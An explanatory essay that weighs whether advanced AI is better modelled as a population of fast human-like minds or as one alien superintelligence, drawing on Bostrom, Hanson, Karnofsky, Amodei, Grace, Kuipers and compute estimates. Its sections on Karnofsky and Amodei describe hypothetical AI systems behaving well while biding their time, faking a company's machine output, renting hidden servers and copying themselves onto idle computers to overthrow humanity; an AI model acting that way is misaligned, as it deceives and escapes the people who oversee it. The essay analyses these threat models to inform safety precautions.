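# Should advanced AI be modelled as a society of fast human-like minds or as a single alien mind?

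## The question and the terms it needs

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what kind of thing they are preparing for. The population picture is the view that advanced AI is best modelled as a very large number of fast, roughly human-like minds that work together as the staff of a company or the citizens of a country do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The single-mind picture is the view that advanced AI is best modelled as one agent, alien in its thinking and goals, and so far above people in ability that those who hold this view compare people to insects or plants.

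Each picture serves as a threat model, a description of what could go wrong that people use to choose precautions. A better lock protects a shopkeeper from burglars but not from dishonest cashiers, so if he fears the cashiers, he counts the till every night instead. Researchers disagree about which threat model fits advanced AI. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), writing at Google DeepMind, observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that researchers developed most current safety methods with one powerful system in mind. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the "single, titanic mind" of older forecasts is almost certainly a mistake, and that machine intelligence will grow the way a city does.

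### Four questions inside one

The choice between the pictures bundles four questions that have separate answers.

The question has four parts. The first is number, meaning whether one AI agent will matter or many. The second is likeness, meaning how closely the minds' reasoning and desires resemble those of people. The third is the size of the gap in ability between AI and people. The fourth is organisation, meaning whether the minds work inside institutions with roles and rules or act alone.

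The number of minds is easy to confuse with their organisation. A reader commenting on an article by AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, distinguished the two well. Minds that run in parallel without communicating, like a thousand students sitting the same exam in separate rooms, gain only from chance differences in what each decides. A collective, such as a university, also organises the work among its minds.

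Mixed answers are common in the literature. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) mentions a "transcending upload", a biological mind that someone copies into a computer and enhances until it is superintelligent. This single mind would be far ahead of everyone else, but it would have begun as a person. The economist Robin Hanson imagines great numbers of "ems", human brains copied into software, which are as human as machine minds could be.

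Tomašev and colleagues propose a "patchwork" hypothesis, in which general ability first appears in a network of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), none of which has it individually. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none could have produced alone. One takes the assignment and delegates the search for news and company filings to a second. A third extracts the figures from the filings, a fourth analyses the trends in code, and the first writes up the result. They trace the idea to Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal that superintelligent ability is more likely to come from many task-bound AI services than from one agent.

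| Case | Number | Likeness | Gap in ability | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population picture | Many | Roughly human | Large in speed and headcount, smaller mind for mind | Companies, nations |
| Single-mind picture | One | Alien | Vast | Alone |
| Transcending upload | One | Human in origin | Vast | Alone |
| Patchwork of agents | Many | Mixed | Small or none for each agent, possibly large for the network | Markets, delegation |
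| Rival superintelligences from several developers | A handful | Alien | Vast | Bargains between them, or none |

An argument can settle one part of the question and leave the others open. Proof that AI companies will run millions of copies of their models would not show whether those copies share people's goals. If a model picked up human habits of thought from human writing, that is evidence about how human-like it is, but not about how many independent agents there will be.

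The patchwork row also shows that the size of the gap depends on whether one measures a member or the whole. Number depends on the same choice. A group agent, such as a corporation, is an organised group that holds beliefs and goals and acts on them as a unit, in ways its individual members may not. Such a group has many members but may count as a single decision-maker.

### One set of weights, many instances

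The way today's AI systems run makes it even harder to say how many minds there are. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful text and carries out tasks well. The weights then stay fixed until the next round of training, and the developer loads identical copies onto many machines. When a user sends a request, a machine combines the weights with a context, which is all the text for that job, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or notes. It uses both to compute the next small piece of text, adds that piece to the context, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

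An instance is one such running copy, with its own instructions, context and task. Two instances of a model share every weight, but they may have no access to each other's work. Whatever an instance has read or decided since it started is stored in its own context, and the other can't see it unless someone gives them a shared file or a channel for messages.

An instance also has nothing like a body. A single conversation can move between computing chips in different parts of the world, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*, an article on how law could hold AI systems to account. Instances can also start other instances. The article cites a claim by the maker of Kimi K2.5 that the model can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task.

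It opens with an invented case set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. These consult other companies' models, which bring in a mapping service nobody in the house has heard of. Three months later two FBI agents come to the door, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. How many AI actors took part? The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they began identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

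"One AI" and "a million AIs" can both describe the same deployment. Suppose a model is holding a million conversations at once. Every instance runs on the same weights, so a flaw that training left in them is present in all million instances, and an engineer looking for that flaw has reason to count one AI. But each instance is doing its own task, so an employer estimating how much labour is available has reason to count a million. Each instance also has its own record of what has happened so far, so false information given to one in a conversation does not spread to the rest.

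Arbel and colleagues want the law to count AI agents by their goals, and they explain why with a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Betty does wrong, Anna always gets the blame, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose both twins are content whenever either gets her way. Punishing one leaves both satisfied, and Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did, so the law has to treat them as one. By this test, a million AI instances could be one agent, a million, or any number between, and nobody can tell which from the hardware or the file of weights. The count depends on what the instances pursue, which outsiders have to infer from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different ends.

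A model's own use of the word "I" doesn't help either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a study of whether changing a model's statements about itself changes its behaviour, works with five things the word could refer to: the weights, the instance, the model's family (the whole line of versions and successors), its goal and its preferences. On the instance reading, even a second process running exactly the same context counts as a different individual, whereas on the family reading next year's model is still the same self.

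### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The standard vocabulary for the gap in ability comes from the third chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, and he distinguishes three ways to reach that level.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a human brain emulated on fast hardware. In the passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours and a millionth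 of that is just under nine hours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group. The bar is high. Bostrom denies that a world population half as large again would clear it, or a better way of running scientific conferences. What would clear it is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with today's technology for communication and a million times today's population. If a scientist of Einstein's calibre turns up once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. (That rate is an assumption of the example, and readers of the book have disputed whether output would follow the headcount.)

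Quality superintelligence, the hardest of the three kinds to picture, is a mind at least as fast as a human one that thinks vastly better. Bostrom concedes that the notion is murky, since nobody has encountered a mind above the human range. He explains it by comparing humans with other animals. People outdo chimpanzees and elephants largely through particular features of the human brain, such as those that make complex language possible, and a larger troop of chimpanzees does not make up the difference. A mind with a further faculty that added as much as language did would be an example of quality superintelligence.

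The forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone who needs a fact from the internet quickly. A person who thinks and acts ten times faster will have it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at ordinary speed will have it only a little sooner than one. On Bostrom's account, speed helps most when a long series of steps has to run in order, and numbers help most when a task splits into parts that different workers can finish and check independently. He thinks quality is in some vague sense the most powerful of the three, because there may be problems that no quantity of ordinary minds could solve.

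In the long run, though, Bostrom holds that all three could achieve the same things. Each could eventually develop the technology to build the others, so their "indirect reach," as he calls it, is equal. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because he says the same of present-day humanity, provided that people can eventually build some form of superintelligence, and humanity is not yet as formidable as one. Equal indirect reach doesn't determine what each could do in a given year, which is what a threat model usually has to address. Bostrom adds that any of the three could build the other two sooner than people could build any of them.

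The population picture mostly combines speed and collective superintelligence, while the single-mind picture is about quality superintelligence. But Bostrom also thinks that if the members of a collective kept improving the links between them, they could eventually fuse into one intellect, so a world that fits the population picture at first might later stop fitting it.

### Singletons and multipolar worlds

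The terms "singleton" and "multipolar" describe who holds power, not how many minds there are. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A superintelligent machine without rivals would be a singleton. So would a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic with billions of citizens who disagree about nearly everything. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no central office, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals come to share the same basic values and so act as one agency. In a multipolar world, several agents of comparable power check one another.

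The terms "singleton" and "multipolar" can each apply to either picture. A million AI instances with a common goal and no outside rival would form a singleton, while three alien superintelligences that hold each other in check would make a multipolar world. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Bostrom notes that where there are many powers, others can overtake or invade a state that ruins itself, and its people can leave. A bad singleton has no rivals to replace it, and its people have nowhere else to go. But a singleton could also solve problems that rivals cannot, such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

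### What turns on the choice

If the danger is one mind, the natural precautions are for its developer to test it before release, work on its alignment (the match between what the system aims at and what the people it answers to want) and contain it until the results are good. If the danger is a population, most of the precautions concern how the agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues propose closed-off markets for AI agents, with audits, records of reputation and human checks on whatever leaves the market, on top of safeguards for each agent. They also warn that a patchwork of agents may have no clear moment of arrival at which anyone would think to test it. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and argues that even perfectly aligned agents can fail as an organisation because of how they interact. Planning for the wrong danger is risky in either case. Evans and colleagues fear policies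 aimed at "preventing a technology that may never exist" while nobody builds the courts, auditors and rival powers that a society of machines would need. If the danger is instead a single mind, relying on those institutions could fail, since courts and auditors can restrain only parties that they can understand and, if necessary, overpower.

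## The case for a nation of fast minds

The most detailed version of the population picture, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), predates today's language models. It applies ordinary economics and social science to a world full of ems, which are human brains emulated on computers. Hanson starts from brains because emulating one would not require anyone to understand thought. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, write a computer model of how each kind of cell responds to signals, and run the combined model. If the cell models are accurate enough, the em has the skills, memories and habits of the person it came from.

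### Hanson's ems

An em's speed depends on how much hardware its owner pays for. Hanson expects that, over a wide range of speeds, an em that runs twice as fast will cost about twice as much per hour. He guesses that a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, experiencing a year in just under nine hours. Managers would often run faster than their staff to keep up with more of them at once.

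Copying changes the labour market even more. A firm that has trained one excellent patent lawyer can run ten thousand copies of her, and has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand original people. Copies of the same person form a clan, whose members know one another's abilities and weaknesses far better than strangers could, trust one another, and rely on one another for advice and money. An em can also copy itself for a job of a few hours, after which the copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", ends or retires to a slow, cheap speed.

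Good workers are paid well because they are scarce, and they would stop being scarce once anyone could copy one for the price of the hardware. Competition would then push em wages down towards the cost of the computers, power and cooling that an em needs. Humans who live on wages would lose their incomes, because no human can survive on that little. People who own land or shares in the em economy would do very well, since in Hanson's scenario that economy doubles every month or so.

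Hanson derives this upheaval from copying, speed and selection, without requiring any mind much cleverer than the cleverest people alive. He assumes that ems are like humans and start out wanting what their originals wanted. Language models reached the market first, and their makers trained them on text instead of scanning people's brains, so their likeness to people needs its own evidence. The economics of copying applies to them whether or not they resemble people.

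### Karnofsky's headcount argument

Hanson wrote mostly about how ems would live and work. In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky used the number of AIs to argue that they could be dangerous. (According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and has since joined Anthropic.) He supposes that people, for some odd reason, keep building AI systems that can plan and do research about as well as humans. He then sets motive aside and asks whether these systems would succeed if they worked together to overthrow humanity.

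The usual argument that advanced AI could be dangerous was that a superintelligence could break into any computer, persuade anyone and design weapons nobody had thought of. Karnofsky does not dispute this argument, but he thinks AI would be dangerous even without such abilities. He assumes a system that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, then considers how many copies of it there could be.

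Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with biological brains to estimate how much computing advanced AI would need. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the developer then uses as much computing to run copies as it used for training, it gets 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky compares this to over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

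The estimates of the computing needed to train and run such a mind are both uncertain. If a copy takes ten times as much computing to run, which is the central estimate in Cotra's report, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. (Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions together would give a bigger population at a later date.) But the argument can hold even if either estimate is off by a factor of ten or even a hundred. As long as training takes vastly more computing than running, anyone with enough computing to train one such mind can also run a great many copies.

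Three hundred million workers would still be a minority, so Karnofsky's argument depends on their number growing. He assumes that each has the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader, and expects them to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip. This could quickly bring their population into the billions.

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop hostile AI systems by switching off the servers, because the systems could wait until they had a real chance of winning, as rebels do before a civil war. They would mostly behave well while ordinary commerce increased their numbers. Meanwhile some of them would look for a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that people could not switch off. They could recruit people to rent it for them, or fake the output of a company's machines so that they appeared to be working for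 the company. To answer the objection that AI systems lack bodies, he asks the reader to imagine another planet with about as many skilled humans as ours, who are trying to destroy our civilisation using only an internet connection, and he thinks we would be right to worry about them.

He would not feel safe with only a few copies running either. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of dry tinder waiting for a spark, because if most of the world's computers are idle or doing less important work, a single escaped system could break into or rent some of them and start copying itself.

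The weak point, to my reader's eye at least, is likely to be the premise about working together.

Karnofsky assumes at the outset that the AI systems agree with one another, but three hundred million people who disagreed would not be an army. He relies on the same assumption when he replies to those who hope that AI systems owned by rival companies and governments would hold one another in check. Rivalry between the owners, he argues, is no protection if the systems on every side prefer to side with each other. That is true, but it follows from the assumption. The post shows that hostile AI systems acting together would not need to be cleverer than people, but it leaves open how likely they are to act together.

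### Amodei's country of geniuses

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, starts from the definition of "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the benefits. Powerful AI is a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it can carry out tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment and robots. The computers used to train it can run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed unless slow equipment or software limits it. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do, and some might have extra training in a speciality.

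Amodei assumes more than Karnofsky, whose AI copies are about as able as people. Each of Amodei's is more able than the best people, so his case depends on ability as well as numbers.

To illustrate the risks, Amodei imagines that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and it takes ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. His figures for speed vary, and the same passage describes AI systems running hundreds of times faster than humans. He lists five things that should worry the national security adviser of a major state, and thinks a competent official would report the gravest security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Fortune (2026) led its coverage of the essay with that judgement.

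The adviser would first want to know what the country intends, and whether it could dominate the world by force or influence. Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance if it chose to. Its people could divide software, cyber operations, weapons research and statecraft among themselves, much as the ministries of a hostile state do. They could take over existing robots and self-driving cars. They could also act through humans, many of whom already carry out the wishes of someone they have never met.

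The next question is whether it would choose to. Amodei worries that training is hard to control and produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be coherent, persistent and destructive. This is a more modest claim than the view that training must make models seek power, which he rejects because he considers them too psychologically complex for such a clean prediction. He also rejects the view that trained systems can't turn on people.

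If the geniuses instead obey whoever hires them, the country is full of mercenaries, and the adviser has to ask who their employers will be. Amodei's chief example is biological weapons. Someone able to make one today probably has years of training, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill thousands usually lacks the skill. A hired genius would give him that skill. Large numbers are dangerous here because there are enough geniuses for every customer to have one, even if the geniuses never conspire.

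One government or company might also control the whole country of AIs. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Obedient machines would remove that limit. Amodei imagines millions of armed drones, surveillance that reads every message, and a strategic adviser he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but his list of possible culprits also includes democracies and AI companies like his own, which he admits is awkward. He writes that if one country's military controlled all the geniuses, it would outsmart other countries at every turn, as humans would outsmart mice in a war. That comparison belongs to the single-mind picture, and it suggests that he imagines a very wide gap in ability.

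The last two worries apply even if the country is peaceful. It could put masses of people out of work or concentrate wealth in very few hands by taking part in the world economy. Its inventions could also change the world so fast that the changes destabilise it.

Amodei says that his analogy of a country of 50 million geniuses is imperfect. The geniuses' motives could lie anywhere from complete obedience to "strange and alien", a range that no human nation covers. He also doubts that good AI systems would reliably keep bad ones in check, because developers use similar training methods, which may fail in all the systems at once. In keeping with this doubt, he proposes guarding against a hostile country by shaping the model's character in training, inspecting its inner workings, monitoring its behaviour and passing laws that make companies disclose what they find. A foreign ministry could not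 do the first two to a foreign population, but they make sense here because the 50 million geniuses are instances of a model that somebody built.

### How many instances the chips could run

The claim that there could be millions of instances is about hardware, so it can be checked at least roughly. The estimate depends on the number of chips, how much text they can process, and how much human work that text represents. The last of these is by far the least certain.

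In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) OpenAI's models generate each day. It estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models rather than training them. Allowing for time when chips are partly idle, these could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, was about 20 trillion. Epoch's final median estimate was 19 trillion.

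If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's chips produce as many tokens as 80 million people. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, a day's work would take up to 8 million tokens, and the same chips would match only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

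An interval that wide gives only a rough idea of the workforce's size. A third method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the brain's (10¹⁵ FLOP per second), gives only about 100,000 workers. That is a seventieth of the median of 7 million. Epoch's post puts the difference at 500 times, which does not fit its own figures. Epoch also counts only work that GPT-5 could do, so the 7 million could not have replaced 7 million employees.

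*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer estimate, for the whole world. It projects shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because this component limits how many AI chips factories can make. It then converts the shipments into a number of top-end Nvidia chips and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as between 33 and 171 million agents using the most capable models. Agents don't sleep or take weekends off, so each can work as many hours as about four full-time employees, which makes the range equivalent to 140 to 700 million workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

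No single company will own all those chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they kept that share and split it evenly, each could run roughly 2 to 17 million agents, which would work as many hours as 9 to 70 million full-time workers. Amodei's figure of 50 million is towards the top of that range. But this estimate assumes no chips are used to train the next model, and it doesn't account for the quality of the work.

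The same chips can't run the full number of minds and also make each one much faster without a trade-off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, predicts that a leading company at the end of 2027 will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is equivalent to 50 million minds at human speed. The 50 depends on how fast people are assumed to think. The forecast assumes each copy produces 500 words a second, which implies a human speed of ten words a second. Using Epoch's estimate of 380 words a minute for human thought, the same copies would run at nearly 80 times human speed.

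| Hardware | Date | Agents or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equal to one training run of 10³⁰ FLOP | About 2036, as forecast in 2022 | About 300 million copies for a year |
| OpenAI's chips for running models | Autumn 2025 | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| 6 per cent of a leading company's computing | End of 2027, forecast | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| AI chips made worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | End of 2027, forecast | 33 to 171 million agents |
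| Anthropic's most-used internal research platform | September 2026, in use | About 30,000 agents at once |

Only the last row describes agents actually at work. Anthropic gave that figure of 30,000 in September 2026, and it excludes everything the company runs for customers. It is about three times the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI had put at around 10,000 a year earlier. Getting from 30,000 agents to tens of millions would take both more chips and more work for the agents to do. There may turn out to be enough computing to run far more agents than anyone wants to employ. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the projected computing served paying customers at today's prices, it would have to bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. On the recent trend, which is already very steep, they expect the leading developers to reach about $1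 trillion by the end of 2027.

### A stage on the way to something larger

Some readers of Amodei's essay object to the size of the country of AIs it describes. Humanity might plausibly meet the challenge of fifty million geniuses thinking at ten times human speed, which they say would suit a film, but they see no reason for growth to stop there. They imagine 50 trillion far greater minds in the asteroid belt, thinking ten thousand times faster than people, next to which humanity would be negligible. They find it suspicious that the time to act should come exactly when AI is the size of a country, since people could act sooner, when it is less dangerous, and will be helpless later.

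The larger scene has a million times as many minds as the country-sized one, each a thousand times faster, so it requires a billion times as much capacity even if no individual mind gets any better. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a billionfold increase takes between thirteen and fourteen years. A Russian news report on the same data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and that in one check a leading chip delivered only about half the throughput that the model predicted. A trend extended over a decade is unreliable, especially here, since AI systems that improve chips and software could shorten the wait and shortages of power or materials could lengthen it. Still, on anything like present trends,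 the country-sized stage would last for years.

Defenders of Amodei's framing reply that his country of geniuses would come before AI on the scale of the asteroid belt. The millions of instances and the moderate gain in speed come from existing plans for data centres, so people will probably face that stage soon, with AI already capable enough for them to lose control of it. How they would handle the trillions matters only if they get through this stage. If they do, and the geniuses cooperate, people will have able help in deciding whether anything larger should exist.

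I find no answer to this in the objection as its makers state it.

Defenders of this reply admit that it has a gap, since a single system might find a way to improve itself so quickly that no country-sized stage ever occurs. They answer that many of the precautions against a country of geniuses would also help prevent such a runaway. That is plausible for guarding chips and watching what models do, but less plausible for precautions that rely on one group of AI systems to check another.

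Hanson accepted long ago that the em society he described would be temporary. He thought it might last only a year or two by the calendar before something stranger replaced it, though a typical em would experience a thousand years or more in that time.

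## The case for companies and societies as the model

Fifty million talented people who never communicated could not run a railway, let alone take over the world. Several writers conclude that power comes mainly from organisation, for machines as much as for people. If so, the right comparison for advanced AI is an institution, such as a company, a government or an economy, and the intelligence of each mind matters less than it seems to.

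### Where human power comes from

Introductions to AI risk often begin by observing that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. They infer that anything more intelligent than humans will dominate humans in turn. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this gets the source of human success wrong. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.)

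She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the ocean. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of the many generations between them, who preserved their discoveries by sharing them. Bob's society also coordinates far better. The most organised event in Alice's life might be an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks and instant messages.

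Grace also doubts that intelligence gives a person a huge advantage over others in the same society. She cites figures showing that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent. She uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. At least in chess, people differ a great deal, with about 2,000 rating points between the best human players and the worst, and perhaps 400 to 2,800 between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

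It follows that a machine as intelligent as one person, with no society behind it, would be about as powerful as Alice. To match a modern genius, it would need access to what humanity has learned and a position in society, which might mean a job, legal rights or people who listen to it. Grace argues that even if it had all of these and was twice as intelligent as any human, it wouldn't have technology twice as good as ours, because any one person adds almost nothing to a society's technology and doubling that contribution would make little difference. The machine could only buy a larger share of the same technology as everyone else.

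Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years. The brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it, but the remaining work still wasn't quick. She thinks anyone who expects a mind somewhat cleverer than a person to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She expects moderately superhuman AI to sell its work in the ordinary economy instead of stockpiling inventions for itself. If its owners keep the proceeds, it will gain power slowly or not at all.

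Grace's argument is a good one against the fear that a single system slightly better than the best human will quickly outdo everyone. But it applies less widely than it first appears to, as Grace largely concedes. She thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, in which case her correction may change little. Some achievements also depend on the best individual rather than total effort. If no human can solve a maths problem above level nine, the first machine to solve a level-ten problem immediately outperforms all of humanity on such problems.

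She also allows that a set of AI systems could achieve what a society can, if together they are more capable than a large number of people. The estimates of chips and instances describe such a set. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI's hardware could run 7 million digital workers, which is seventy times the staff of the Manhattan Project. The low end of its range is four times that staff. Those workers could do only what GPT-5 can do, and a bomb programme also needs people to build and run factories. Still, Grace's argument leaves a danger in place. It comes more from the amount of organised labour than from the cleverness of one system, as Karnofsky had already argued.

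Bostrom, in his comparison with chimpanzees, treats language as a feature of the human brain that no number of chimpanzees could replace. But much of the value of language is that it lets people pool what they know, and Grace suspects that some of the differences between human brains and those of other apes help with communication. The human case therefore supports both models, because a better brain made human society possible and society then produced most of what humans have achieved. Grace's argument concerns minds somewhat better than ours, so it can't rule out a further mental faculty that would matter as much as language did.

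### Corporations as the existing example

Grace also takes the usual case for an AI catastrophe and replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, because those that do so make money. Nobody knows how to give one a goal that fits human welfare exactly, and a goal such as maximising revenue is useful for a while but harmful if pursued without limits. A large corporation can also do far more than any individual. The same reasoning then implies that corporations will take control of the future and make it worthless. They do cause serious problems, but people do not generally think that they will end humanity, so the reasoning must be missing a step.

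She considers what the missing step could be. Perhaps corporations are safe because they consist of humans, who can rein them in, or because they are not clever enough, or because they do not pursue their goals consistently enough. She says the argument about AI must then state these conditions, so that people can check whether they hold for AI. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether they do. The condition about human members looks especially fragile. An employee who receives a monstrous order may refuse it, leak it or work slowly. If a company's staff were all AI instances, they would do this only if somebody had trained them to.

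A decade earlier, Kuipers (2012) had argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations already are artificial intelligent agents. Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, starts from a standard textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A corporation does both, and it also makes plans, owns property and signs contracts. It keeps its knowledge in databases and in the minds and skills of its staff, and it draws conclusions through its business procedures. Kuipers puts companies in one genus with governments, unions and churches. He illustrates their independence from the people in them with Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 and could not have done so if Jobs and the company had been the same agent.

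Kuipers describes the corporation as an agent that is not much like a person. It can't feel pain, shame or guilt, so it has no conscience. It has no fixed lifespan, so it can benefit from compound interest over several decades. Corporations can split, merge and own one another, and can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. The law can assign rights and duties to humans fairly easily because their number and identities are stable. AI agents that copy themselves would create the same difficulty as dummy companies, but faster.

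Kuipers considers the risk of a robot takeover very small. He adds that a robot need not have any drive to survive, whereas competition removes corporations that fail to protect their wealth. He fears that corporations will subjugate people rather than wipe them out, leaving them like chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction.

He does not think this outcome is inevitable, and his remedy goes beyond the law. Society restrains selfish people partly by making them ashamed. This can't work on companies, which have no feelings, so he hopes they can come to rely on the moral sense of the humans inside them. But he also imagines a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders. He presents it as the extreme of automation, but his remedy would also fail there, because the company would have nobody inside it to feel ashamed.

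Organisations may even make themselves more intelligent, which is what people most fear from AI. In the usual story, a sufficiently clever machine improves its own thinking, uses that improvement to find others, and ends up far more intelligent than humans. Benthall argues in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* that organisations already improve themselves in this way by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. Benthall counts an organisation's computers as part of it, and concludes that many organisations are already more intelligent than any human and are working to become more so. Anyone who accepts the usual story should therefore worry about organisations whose motives are unlike human ones.

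In a post on the forum LessWrong, Benthall quotes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who had defended the usual view of superintelligence. Muehlhauser said that a superintelligence would be at least as good as people at nearly everything, including composing music and proving theorems, whereas no organisation is. He added that the brains of an organisation's members have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall answers that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that many organisations own warehouses full of computers.

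One reader of the post objected that organisations get severely diminishing returns as they grow. The reply was that they "rule the world anyway", and that humanity has advanced enormously since its hunter-gatherer days despite diminishing returns. Neither side could say how far self-improvement might go. Every organisation in history has had to work with human brains, which it could train and equip but not redesign. Engineers at a company made of AI instances could retrain the model that all its workers run on, so the record of human organisations is little guide to where such a company's limit would be.

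### What follows if AI is like a corporation

People draw quite different conclusions from this likeness, and the conclusions need different amounts of support.

Corporations and intelligent machines can both be dangerous. Companies are building the most advanced AI, and a badly behaved company with a million AI workers would be worse than one without them. Kuipers comes close to saying that corporations are the real danger and that intelligent machines are a distraction. That view relies only on corporations being powerful and indifferent to people. Many of them plainly are, but that doesn't make AI less dangerous.

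Another conclusion is that AI will be no worse than corporations. AI systems would be large and capable, with aims somewhat different from ours, and governments and other organisations would limit the damage, as they do now with corporations. Grace describes such a world to show what would follow if her corporation argument were right. She doesn't predict it, and she still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern. This conclusion requires the closest match between AI and corporations, since a single important difference could defeat it. Corporations make decisions through slow meetings, can't copy their best employees and need humans for almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the single-mind picture, has a longer list of such differences.

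The model's most useful implication is that the tools that restrain corporations could also restrain AI. Courts, auditors, insurers and competition authorities control organisations that no official fully understands. These tools could work even if AI were more harmful than a corporation, but they would need something to act on. A court can seize a company's property, jail its directors and make its employees testify. An AI agent has none of these unless somebody arranges an equivalent. Much recent work on AI as a society is about how to arrange this.

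### Institutions for machines

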